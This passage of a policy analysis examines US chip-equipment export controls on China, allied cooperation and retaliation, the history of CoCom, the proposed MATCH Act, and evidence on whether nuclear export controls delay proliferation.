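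Equipment exports to China from the other exporters rose by an average of 66% after the American controls, or about $11.5 billion a year. They rose by 139% from the EU, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan, but fell by 38% from Taiwan. The overall increase took about eight months to become pronounced, and most of it followed the American rules of late 2023 rather than those of 2022.

These results fit both backfilling and stockpiling, but three points make backfilling look less important. First, Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in American equipment exports, so there is little sign of lost American sales for foreign firms to replace. Second, the largest increase came from the EU, where the dominant exporter is ASML. No American company makes a competing lithography machine, so ASML's extra sales can hardly have replaced an American rival's. Third, Bonnet and colleagues suggest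 that Chinese firms hurried to buy because they expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

The third problem is that customs data record where a machine was shipped from, not who made it. Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore, and Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia. According to the CSIS paper, the three American firms' sales to China were 1.6 times American equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Some of Singapore's increase may therefore be sales by American companies. The paper also finds that these firms' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024.

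The House committee's data on blacklisted buyers are stronger evidence of backfilling. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The lists grew over those years, so some of the increase came from existing customers that Washington had newly listed. But the American firms' sales were counted using the same lists and still fell. Tokyo Electron competes directly with all three American firms, so it probably won some of their orders.

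The American loss was small compared with the whole market. A fall of 56% to $786 million implies a loss of about $1 billion a year, when the five firms together were selling $38 billion. American firms also found other Chinese customers. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that Lam's sales to blacklisted companies fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while its sales to companies that Washington would soon blacklist rose by about $2 billion. The committee wants much stricter controls, so it has reason to stress how much equipment got through, but its figures come from the toolmakers.

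Studies of American suppliers as a whole find larger costs. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarised in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, found that suppliers affected by the controls also avoided Chinese firms that were not targets, and did not make up for this with new partners in allied countries. Both sides may have been cautious, since a foreign buyer may prefer a supplier that Washington is less likely to restrict. ITIF (2025), an American technology policy institute, modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market for American chip companies, which is far from what has happened to the toolmakers so far, and warned that lower revenue would mean less research.

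### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers, as well as foreign ones, are possible replacements. Chinese firms supplied 1.3% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2020 and 3.2% in 2023. Estimates of their share of the Chinese market in 2023 range from about 10% to 15%. Their weakest area is lithography, where domestic machines met only about 1% of China's needs in 2026.

Researchers disagree, even within CSIS, about how much of this growth the controls caused. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that unilateral American rules "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American tools. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that allied controls clearly accelerated a drive that had begun long before. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* accepts that the controls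 increased China's desire for its own tools but doubts that they sped up its progress. Beijing set targets for domestic equipment in 2015, and research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though its growth rate has slowed somewhat since 2021.

Allen's figures leave out Huawei's private investment in chipmaking equipment, which could be large. They also end too early to show the effect of a Chinese policy from December 2025 that requires chip plants to buy at least half their equipment at home. One of his examples shows how hard the causes are to separate. In 2019, the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working to replace American technology, although no significant American control yet applied to YMTC. The company was responding to the treatment of other Chinese firms and to what it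 expected next. If fear of future controls was enough to prompt this work, removing the present ones would probably not restore the lost trust.

In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress, lacked momentum and posed no competitive threat, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The same week ASML's finance chief said that the MATCH Act, an American bill against further sales of immersion machines to China, would speed up Chinese development. Both claims could be true despite the apparent conflict, because Chinese plants have little reason to try an unproven domestic machine while they can still buy a good Dutch one. But ASML would lose sales under the bill, so it has a commercial interest in making the second claim.

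### How China raises the price of joining

China can also punish a government for restricting exports. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its new rules and shortly before Japan's took effect, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. These metals go into specialised chips and optical equipment, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. In December 2024, a day after the new American controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban about a year later. In 2025 it also added controls on rare earths.

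A licence requirement lets Beijing adjust the pressure on each buyer without announcing a ban. Licence applications also show it which companies rely on Chinese products. SIPRI notes that the controls have given China a far more detailed picture of this reliance, including among European companies.

Japan faced this risk when deciding whether to join the United States. Some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared that joining would provoke China and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. China has since used export controls against Japan in a different dispute, about Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's comments on a possible conflict over Taiwan. Those controls showed Tokyo how China might retaliate against Japan's equipment rules.

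The costs can spread beyond equipment makers, as they did to Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes cheap, basic chips for cars. The United States put its parent company, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and in September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which brought in Nexperia. The Dutch government then used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, and its Chinese chief executive lost his post. The government denied acting under American pressure. But according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026), court documents report that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might get an exemption if it removed the chief executive.

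China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. More than 70% of them pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, so the factories in Europe could not supply customers directly. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that they might have to close plants, and Honda had to stop production in Mexico. China eased the block in November, after the United States suspended the ownership rule as part of their trade truce. The Netherlands later gave up control of the company. European carmakers found a way around the shortage only in January 2026.

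The Dutch government itself decided to seize Nexperia, so the American rule was not the sole cause. But European carmakers were harmed by a dispute that began with that rule, and the United States then gave up the rule in exchange for benefits of its own. Tan makes a similar complaint about the H200. Making the chip requires EUV machines, which the Netherlands refuses to sell to China, yet Washington approved the finished chip for sale there.

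Retaliation can fall on an industry with no connection to the controlled item, rather than on the supplier that joined the ban, as it did in the example at the start of this section. Compensating ASML would not help Volvo, so the full cost of Dutch cooperation may be much higher than ASML's lost sales.

### Who would pay the allies?

Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls if it wants allied cooperation to last. Japan and the Netherlands have firms with deep ties to the Chinese market, and their governments have to defend the losses at home while US policy keeps changing. The argument fits the model well, since the United States values denial most and can best afford to compensate its allies. What form the compensation should take is less clear.

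Cash would be the simplest form of compensation. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, and the committee's figures imply about $5.8 billion for Tokyo Electron. If a new rule cut those sales by a quarter, the two firms would together lose about $4.5 billion a year in revenue and less in profit. The United States could afford to cover this, but Congress would have to give public money to ASML, one of the fifty most valuable companies in the world, while American toolmakers got nothing for their own losses. The baseline would also be contentious, because stockpiling inflated sales in 2024, and compensation based on that year would pay firms for orders they were about to lose anyway.

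Compensating allies with market access avoids a vote on foreign subsidies. The House committee suggests lower tariffs or better terms for allied toolmakers, possibly with joint investment in the industry. It would also bar chip plants that use American or allied equipment from using Chinese equipment, which would give allied firms a protected market to replace the one they gave up. Chipmakers would then bear part of the burden, because they would have fewer suppliers. Exempting an ally from a tariff that Washington has only just imposed is closer to lifting a penalty than to paying compensation.

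The closest existing arrangement is a trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan that Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* recommends as a model. Taiwan gets better access to the American market and in return must align its export rules with American ones. The agreement does not compensate Taiwan for particular lost sales.

Tan proposes that allies protect one another against Chinese retaliation. If China cut off one ally, the others would together restrict goods that China needs, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. They would also invest jointly in plants to package basic chips outside China, and the United States would warn its partners before changing its rules. Threatening collective retaliation creates a second collective-action problem, because each ally would have to give up some of its own exports to defend another country's industry. Joint investment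 is slower but depends less on allies holding firm during a crisis. The G7 set up a platform on economic coercion in 2023, and the United States has since launched Pax Silica, a partnership to strengthen chip supply chains. Tan treats both as starting points, and neither reimburses a country for the exports it gives up.

The United States already makes one concession to allied toolmakers by exempting Japan and the Netherlands from much of its extraterritorial control. The exemption lets their firms keep sales that Washington could have tried to stop, at no cost to the American budget. But it puts American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because they face stricter rules than Tokyo Electron does when they compete for the same customers. They therefore have good reason to lobby against the exemption, and the committee wants to end it unless the allies match American controls. Any compensation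 that Washington can withdraw by changing a regulation is similarly insecure, as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC learned when Washington replaced their open-ended waivers with annual approvals.

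## Pressure on allies through extraterritorial law

The United States can threaten an ally's companies with penalties instead of compensating the ally for lost sales. Many advanced machines contain American parts or depend on American technology, and the United States claims the right to control these machines even when foreign firms make and sell them abroad. This extraterritorial control lets it penalise a company for a sale that the company's own government allows.

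A U.S. threat to enforce its law extraterritorially stops an ally from selling only if the ally believes it. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the United States too, so allies may expect it to back down. During the Cold War they often expected this and were often right.

### Bargaining inside CoCom

The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to end aid to any country that knowingly sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but let him make exceptions. Western Europe badly needed the aid, which gave the United States leverage. But presidents made the exceptions and never cut off a CoCom member, because the aid was meant to strengthen those countries against the Soviet Union.

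After the Korean War, the allies pressed for shorter control lists, and CoCom shortened them in 1954. China still faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain stopped applying the extra restrictions and most other members followed. The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that in the late 1950s and the 1960s Washington generally put alliance unity first, deferred to its partners' wish for a narrow embargo and worked with them on enforcement. CoCom functioned reasonably well under this approach.

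Members' discipline weakened during the détente of the 1970s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the number of exceptions in the thousands a year, though members requested only 1,087 in 1977. American firms received some of the riskiest approvals. The Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the committee altogether.

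In the late 1970s American officials wanted to widen export controls. The Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department in 1976, argued that knowing how to make a product mattered more than the product itself. The department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States urged its partners to restrict even personal computers with common commercial uses. The partners objected that Washington was using security controls to punish Soviet behaviour.

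CoCom decisions required unanimity, so the United States could veto sales, but any other member could veto additions to the control list. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade, so longer lists would have cost most of them little overall. They still resisted additions, partly because particular companies depended on that trade and partly because European governments thought it improved relations with Moscow.

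### The Siberian pipeline

By 1981 West European companies had agreed to supply pipe and compressor turbines for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and the Soviet Union would pay with the gas. European governments wanted the jobs and the fuel. The Reagan administration thought the project would earn Moscow hard currency and give it influence over its customers.

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European firms could still build turbines to General Electric's designs, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licences, including for contracts they had already signed.

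Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Britain directed firms not to comply with the American ban, and West Germany and Italy also backed their companies. The United States responded by denying American oil and gas technology to the firms that shipped equipment. Meanwhile, it offered to extend its own grain sales agreement with the Soviet Union, so the allies could fairly complain that American farmers were keeping their Soviet customers.

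Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982, and the pipeline went ahead. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, including stronger controls on strategic goods, but France denied having agreed to anything.

The threat failed because the allies also had authority over their firms and used it. It also met resistance from Britain, France, West Germany and Italy at the same time. Punishing one British turbine maker was a commercial matter, but a long trade conflict with all four countries would have damaged the alliance that the sanctions were supposed to serve. In addition, CoCom had never agreed to withhold pipeline equipment. When the United States sought tighter rules on computers, which were closer to military use, the members reached an agreement in 1984.

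### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules began in 1982, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, started shipping computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. It told Japanese officials that they were simpler models. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japan's trade ministry at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the affair became public only in 1987.

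Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so nobody knows how much difference the sale made. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. This is how restraint breaks down in an assurance game. The French government defended its firms' sales by saying that the French machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well".

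Japan barred Toshiba Machine from selling to communist countries for a year. A court fined the company two million yen and gave two employees suspended sentences. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Norway closed the Kongsberg subsidiary that had handled the sale.

In mid-1987 the US Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products for at least two years. American manufacturers that used Toshiba components lobbied against this, and the 1988 trade act was far milder. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg subsidiary and, with exceptions, barred the federal government from buying from their parent companies. By then Japan had raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff.

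American pressure achieved more here than in the pipeline dispute. Japan already accepted that the machines should not be sold to the Soviet Union, so Washington was asking it to enforce a shared rule. Toshiba also valued the American market far more than its Soviet orders. But American companies needed Toshiba too, so Washington could not impose the harshest penalty.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

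The lasers in ASML's immersion DUV machines come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. Suppose ASML builds one of these machines in the Netherlands and sells it to a Chinese chip plant for €50 million, and the American parts that would themselves need a licence for China are worth €6 million, or 12% of the price.

American law can apply to the machine in two ways. The first depends on the value of its American parts. A foreign-made product is generally exempt if the share of its value that comes from controlled American content is no more than a set limit, called the *de minimis* threshold. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. At 12%, the machine could therefore go to China without an American licence but not to Iran. Reuters reported in 2020 that American officials had applied this test to ASML's EUV machines,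 found less than 25% American content, and so had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale to SMIC.

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, depends on how a product is made. It can cover a foreign-made item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule applies only to the goods, buyers and destinations that American regulations name, so Washington can widen it by naming more.

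Neither test affects American control over spare parts. A Cymer laser module sent to China separately as a replacement remains an American item wherever it ships from.

| Rules in force or proposed | What brings the machine under American law | Result for a sale to an advanced Chinese-owned plant |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Controlled American parts worth more than 25% of the price | No American licence needed for the machine |
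| October 2023 | Any controlled American part, unless the exporting country lists the machine itself | American licence needed until September 2024, then a Dutch one |
| December 2024 | A single chip made with American technology | Dutch licence only, because the Netherlands is exempt |
| MATCH Act, April 2026 bill | Any controlled American part, or a single chip made with American technology | The Netherlands must ban the sale, or the United States will |

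In October 2023, nine months after reaching an informal understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, the Biden administration lowered the US-content threshold to zero for certain lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. The change covered the older ASML models that the first Dutch rule had left out. The zero threshold stopped applying once the exporting country put the machine on its own control list, as the Netherlands did in September 2024.

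The December 2024 rules went further by covering many foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American technology. The research firm Rhodium Group called this a "single chip de minimis", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Almost every tool contains such a chip, because chipmakers everywhere rely on American machines or design software.

The exemption for 33 countries prevented a repeat of the pipeline dispute. Washington exempted countries it expected to adopt comparable controls, and left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. Exempt governments could make licensing decisions under their own laws, and the United States did not have to enforce its rules on ASML and Tokyo Electron against the wishes of the Dutch and Japanese governments. Washington could still apply its rules to a country's exports by removing that country from the list. But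 the exemption rewarded allies before they had acted, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan then matched the American restrictions on particular Chinese companies.

### The MATCH Act

American legislators concluded that allies had had enough time to align their controls, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would set them a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate bill of the same name also had bipartisan sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The two bills differ mainly in tone, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

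The House bill sets the following timetable for the Commerce and State Departments, which would coordinate with the Departments of Defense and Energy.

| Time after enactment | Required step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin talks with every allied country that makes the covered equipment |
| 60 days | List the equipment and the Chinese plants to be covered |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
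| 150 days | Tighten American rules, and either certify that all the allies have matching controls or name those that do not and extend American controls to them |
| Up to 240 days | Final deadline, if the departments grant their single waiver |

To match the bill's controls, an ally would have to refuse to sell the covered equipment anywhere in China and refuse to supply or service almost anything under American jurisdiction at particular Chinese plants, or adopt different rules with the same practical effect. The bill mainly targets China but also applies to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

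The equipment definition includes a test of foreign availability. It covers tools that China and the other target countries cannot produce in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The bill then sets a minimum list, whatever the tools' performance:

- all immersion DUV lithography machines
- tools for etching and filling the vertical connections that run through stacked chips, as in high-bandwidth memory
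- cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
- machines that deposit cobalt, a metal used in the wiring of advanced chips

It also includes everything that already needs an American licence for China, and presumes most other listed chipmaking tools are covered unless officials remove them. The words "regardless of overlay" matter for ASML because earlier rules used overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next, to separate restricted immersion machines from permitted ones.

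The restricted plants include any that make advanced chips. They also include all plants of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and China's toolmakers, even those that make only basic chips. Another company's plants can also be restricted if it has a joint venture or research agreement with one of these companies. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt as long as their ownership stays the same.

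Servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Because ASML's machines need regular maintenance, a servicing ban would gradually affect machines that Chinese companies already own. Export licences cannot affect machines after delivery, so stockpiling would give less protection against a servicing ban than against export restrictions.

If an ally missed the deadline, the departments could claim jurisdiction over its machines under the zero-threshold and single-chip tests. Alternatively, they could restrict what foreign companies do with essential parts already under American jurisdiction. Cymer, for example, could then supply a laser only if ASML kept it out of a machine bound for China. The Dutch government could order ASML to deliver the machine, as France ordered Dresser's subsidiary to deliver its compressors, but it could not order Cymer's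 factory in San Diego to supply the laser.

The bill also makes the threat more believable. Under its terms, officials "shall" extend American controls, so they could not quietly let the deadline pass. The only waiver lasts at most 90 days and requires proof that allies are taking "concrete, verifiable steps". Officials may lift the controls once a late ally complies, but must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

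A public deadline, however, would give Chinese companies 150 to 240 days to buy what they could before allied rules changed, as they did between the American rules of 2022 and the Dutch rules of 2023. The bill requires officials to report what they have done about stockpiling before they extend the deadline.

### The version in the defence bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors needed to attach it to a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass. In July 2026, as Chow reported, legislators moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On the morning of 8 December, the act still looked likely to be left out. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Later that day, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee released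 the text of the defence bill, which included a version of the act.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that this version was softer than the original. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The fullest summary, in the Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), names immersion DUV machines and advanced bonding tools, which join stacked chips. It also reports that this version keeps the 150 days for issuing rules and would still extend American controls to allies that do not align with them.

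Neither account lists what changed. McGuire's reference to "several" tools suggests a shorter list than the April bill's broad presumption, but bonding tools are now named, and they were not on that bill's minimum list. Adding them would affect a second Dutch company, BESI, and the South Korean firm Hanmi. The exemption for existing foreign-owned plants, which Korean coverage emphasised, was already in the April bill, so it is not one of the concessions.

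The act was not yet law on 9 December, when the House had still to vote on this text.

### Responses from The Hague, Brussels, Paris and Tokyo

The Dutch cabinet rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Kabinet wijst Amerikaanse MATCH Act over ASML-export af* (2026). The following week the cabinet said the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it, as Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reported. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything they could to get the proposal scrapped.

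Sjoerdsma then cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington, where he was due to hold meetings on 9 and 10 December, just after the text came out. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, describes the minister's aim more modestly, as getting the law changed. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That is roughly a full year of ASML's sales in China, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

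Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally. France and Japan do not appear to have protested as publicly. Japan has at least as much at stake, since the bill could affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. But the country relies on the United States for its defence and is in a dispute with China, so it has reason to negotiate in private.

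The EU could use two legal instruments, although there is no report that it is preparing to. One is its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in an annex. The Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to that list. In 2018 it added the American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. If the MATCH Act were added, ASML would similarly face a European penalty for complying and an American one for refusing.

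The EU's 2023 anti-coercion instrument allows it to impose tariffs on a country, or restrict its investment, services and access to public contracts, if that country uses trade measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. A law that penalises Dutch exports until the Netherlands adopts specified controls comes close to that description. But using the instrument would require the support of a qualified majority of member states, and most member states have no lithography industry to defend.

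After American sanctions on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, some European leaders wanted to freeze American assets or impose travel bans on American officials. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the economist Agathe Demarais, who called these proposals far-fetched but thought they showed how furious allies were.

### Have allies moved only under threat?

The sponsors argue that allied companies take the business that American toolmakers have to refuse, and that a deadline gives diplomats the leverage to stop this. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the act would create a level playing field. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a press release from Congressman Baumgartner's office, Representative Rich McCormick says the act would make sure allies stand "shoulder-to-shoulder" with the United States. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's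 rising sales to blacklisted Chinese companies support the sponsors' complaint about allied companies, though the American loss was small.

There is also some evidence that American threats influenced the Dutch government. A former Biden administration official interviewed for *Hard Then, Harder Now* said the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", with American "hammers in the background". In 2024 the administration warned allies that it was considering the most severe trade restrictions available if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying China with advanced technology. The Netherlands extended its licensing to older immersion machines that September.

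The order of events fits the sponsors' argument but does not prove it. The official was describing his own side's negotiating success, and the Dutch government may have had its own security reasons. The Netherlands had also stopped EUV exports in 2019, when American law could not reach the machine. Washington pressed hard for that decision, but it had to rely on persuasion and the wider relationship. So "only under threat" overstates the case. Allies have restricted the most advanced tools under less coercion than older ones, which earn more in China and which they consider less dangerous.

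Extraterritorial control worked most clearly against a company whose government did not resist. In 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei. TSMC could not run its plants without American tools, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders, and Taiwan's government did not tell it to continue. In 1982, by contrast, European governments told their turbine makers to continue filling orders despite American controls. The Dutch cabinet has promised to fight the MATCH Act, but it has not said it would order ASML to defy American law.

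American leverage over ASML is probably greater than it was over the turbine makers, because ASML would find American parts harder to replace. ChinaTalk notes that Washington could in theory fine a company that violated the rule, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. But ASML also has leverage over the United States, because cutting it off entirely would stop it from building machines for Intel, Micron and TSMC's American plants. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with Toshiba, and settled for penalties that American manufacturers could tolerate. Fines, or conditions on individual lasers, are therefore more credible threats than a complete cut-off.

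### What pressure costs the United States

Critics warn that foreign companies will respond by removing American parts from their products. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the satellite industry, where American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005 after Washington tightened its controls. European manufacturers advertised satellites free of controlled American components. A slump in telecommunications also disrupted the market in those years, so the controls may not explain the whole fall.

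The Japanese firm Gigaphoton already makes lasers that compete with Cymer's for immersion machines, so ASML has one possible substitute. Under the old 25% threshold, a company near the limit could escape American control by replacing a few parts. Under the zero threshold, replacing only some of the American parts does not help, and the single-chip test would still cover a machine with no American parts if one of its chips came from a factory that uses American tools. The stricter rule therefore makes replacing American parts less useful in the short run. In the long run, it gives foreign companies and governments a reason to support alternatives to American chipmaking tools as well, which is much harder but would hurt the United States more.

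The sovereignty objection applies even if Washington never enforces the act. An ally that met the deadline would restrict ASML under its own law, and its own officials would decide on licences, but Congress would have chosen the policy. The ally could not relax it later without triggering American controls. Under CoCom, by contrast, allies could refuse additions to the list, and the 2024 exemption let them decide how much to restrict.

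Predictions of damage to alliances have been too gloomy before. In 1982 the French foreign minister said that the pipeline sanctions could mark "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". A year later Britain, West Germany and Italy accepted new American nuclear missiles on their territory. But the nearby Soviet threat gave them a strong reason to move on from the dispute, and the Netherlands faces no comparable danger from China.

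Public threats can also make it harder for an ally to agree. Dutch ministers might have accepted further limits on immersion machines in a quiet negotiation, as they did in 2023 and 2024. But they have told voters that the Netherlands will not take orders from Congress, so adopting the same limits before an American deadline would now hurt them politically.

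## What incomplete cooperation achieves

An export control can be worth having even if the buyer eventually gets the item. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1958 that such controls should reduce another country's military strength "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country imposing them. A leaky control might do that by stopping some buyers entirely, delaying others, making them pay more for something worse, or alerting other governments to a buyer's plans.

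Delay and warning do not always occur together. Britain's control on inverters did little to delay Pakistan, but British officials had already worked out from Pakistan's purchases that it was building centrifuges. A country that makes everything at home leaves no such evidence, so a control that blocked every foreign purchase could deprive governments of this warning.

Export controls delay acquisition by raising its cost, but only for a limited time. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models how the delay ends. As a technology gets cheaper, more governments and groups find it worth acquiring, and keeping it from them takes more enforcement, until the burden may exceed what the supplying governments can sustain.

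### Why success is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what a buyer would have done without the controls. The buyers that suppliers refuse are also often the ones that want the item most, which makes controls look weaker than they are.

Suppose ten governments want a nuclear weapon, and nine of them would get one if suppliers sold freely. Controls persuade six of the ten not to try. The other four are the most determined, and three of them succeed. Controls have then cut the number of new nuclear states from nine to three, but anyone who counts only the programmes that went ahead will conclude that controls fail three times out of four.

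Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred most countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible. Washington has therefore ended up imposing sanctions on countries that had little to lose from a break with it, and those countries rarely gave in.

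The argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because a programme that never started leaves little evidence. It is more persuasive where documents show a government changing course after a specific threat, as South Korea did in 1976. Chips pose a different selection problem, because the American rules cover the products that China was already trying hardest to make. Fast growth in those industries therefore does not show that the rules caused it.

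### Centrifuges without imports

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser on non-proliferation, makes the most direct case against nuclear export controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers could control. The 1960s design is much less efficient than a modern centrifuge, but it needs no exotic steel or carbon fibre, and the tools and knowledge to make it are now common.

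Kemp examined centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with once-secret American and British studies of how hard it would be. According to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), he concluded that 14 countries had succeeded with a minimum of people and technical resources, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports his finding that present-day policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied. A centrifuge plant is also small and uses little power, so a secret one is hard to find. Kemp therefore wants governments to do more to address the reasons states want the bomb.

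Export controls that can't stop a country from building its first centrifuge may still slow it from building the thousands it needs for a bomb. Engineers measure enrichment in units of separative work, and it takes roughly 5,000 units to turn natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. If a basic centrifuge does one unit a year, a government needs about 5,000 of them, all running reliably for months, to make one bomb a year.

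Buyers' behaviour is also some evidence against Kemp. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all spent heavily on foreign designs and parts, sometimes from smugglers such as the Khan network. If building at home had been nearly as quick, they would have had little reason to spend the money and risk exposure. They may have underestimated what they could do alone, but controls can still hamper a government that wrongly believes it needs imports.

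### Why later programmes took longer

The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch accepts that controls seldom stop a determined government, but argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that their main effects are indirect. A government that cannot buy a complete plant has to develop one itself or assemble it from illicit purchases, and it loses years to failed suppliers and faulty parts. Other governments can use those years for diplomacy or pressure.

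Nuclear weapons programmes did slow down. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans found that all seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

A delay of this length can prevent a government from getting a weapon at all. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a government will abandon its programme, because its leader falls or a rival becomes less threatening. A programme that needs seven years then has about a 30% chance of ending before it produces a weapon. One that needs 17 years has about a 58% chance. Libya, for example, began buying centrifuge technology from Khan in the 1990s and gave up its programme in December 2003 without having enriched any uranium.

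Hymans, however, attributes the slowdown to bad management rather than export controls. Many of the later projects belonged to governments whose leaders interfered with their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promoted people for loyalty. These practices would have slowed the projects even without export controls.

Koch and Hymans explain the same small set of cases, and the causes they identify probably reinforced each other, because bad management does more damage when a laboratory cannot buy a finished plant. Iran received centrifuge designs in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a chain of centrifuges until 2006. Export controls, the aftermath of the war with Iraq, technical failures and Iran's suspension of the work under diplomatic pressure were all obstacles during those 19 years. Nobody can say with much confidence how many years each one added.

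### Countries that did not want the bomb

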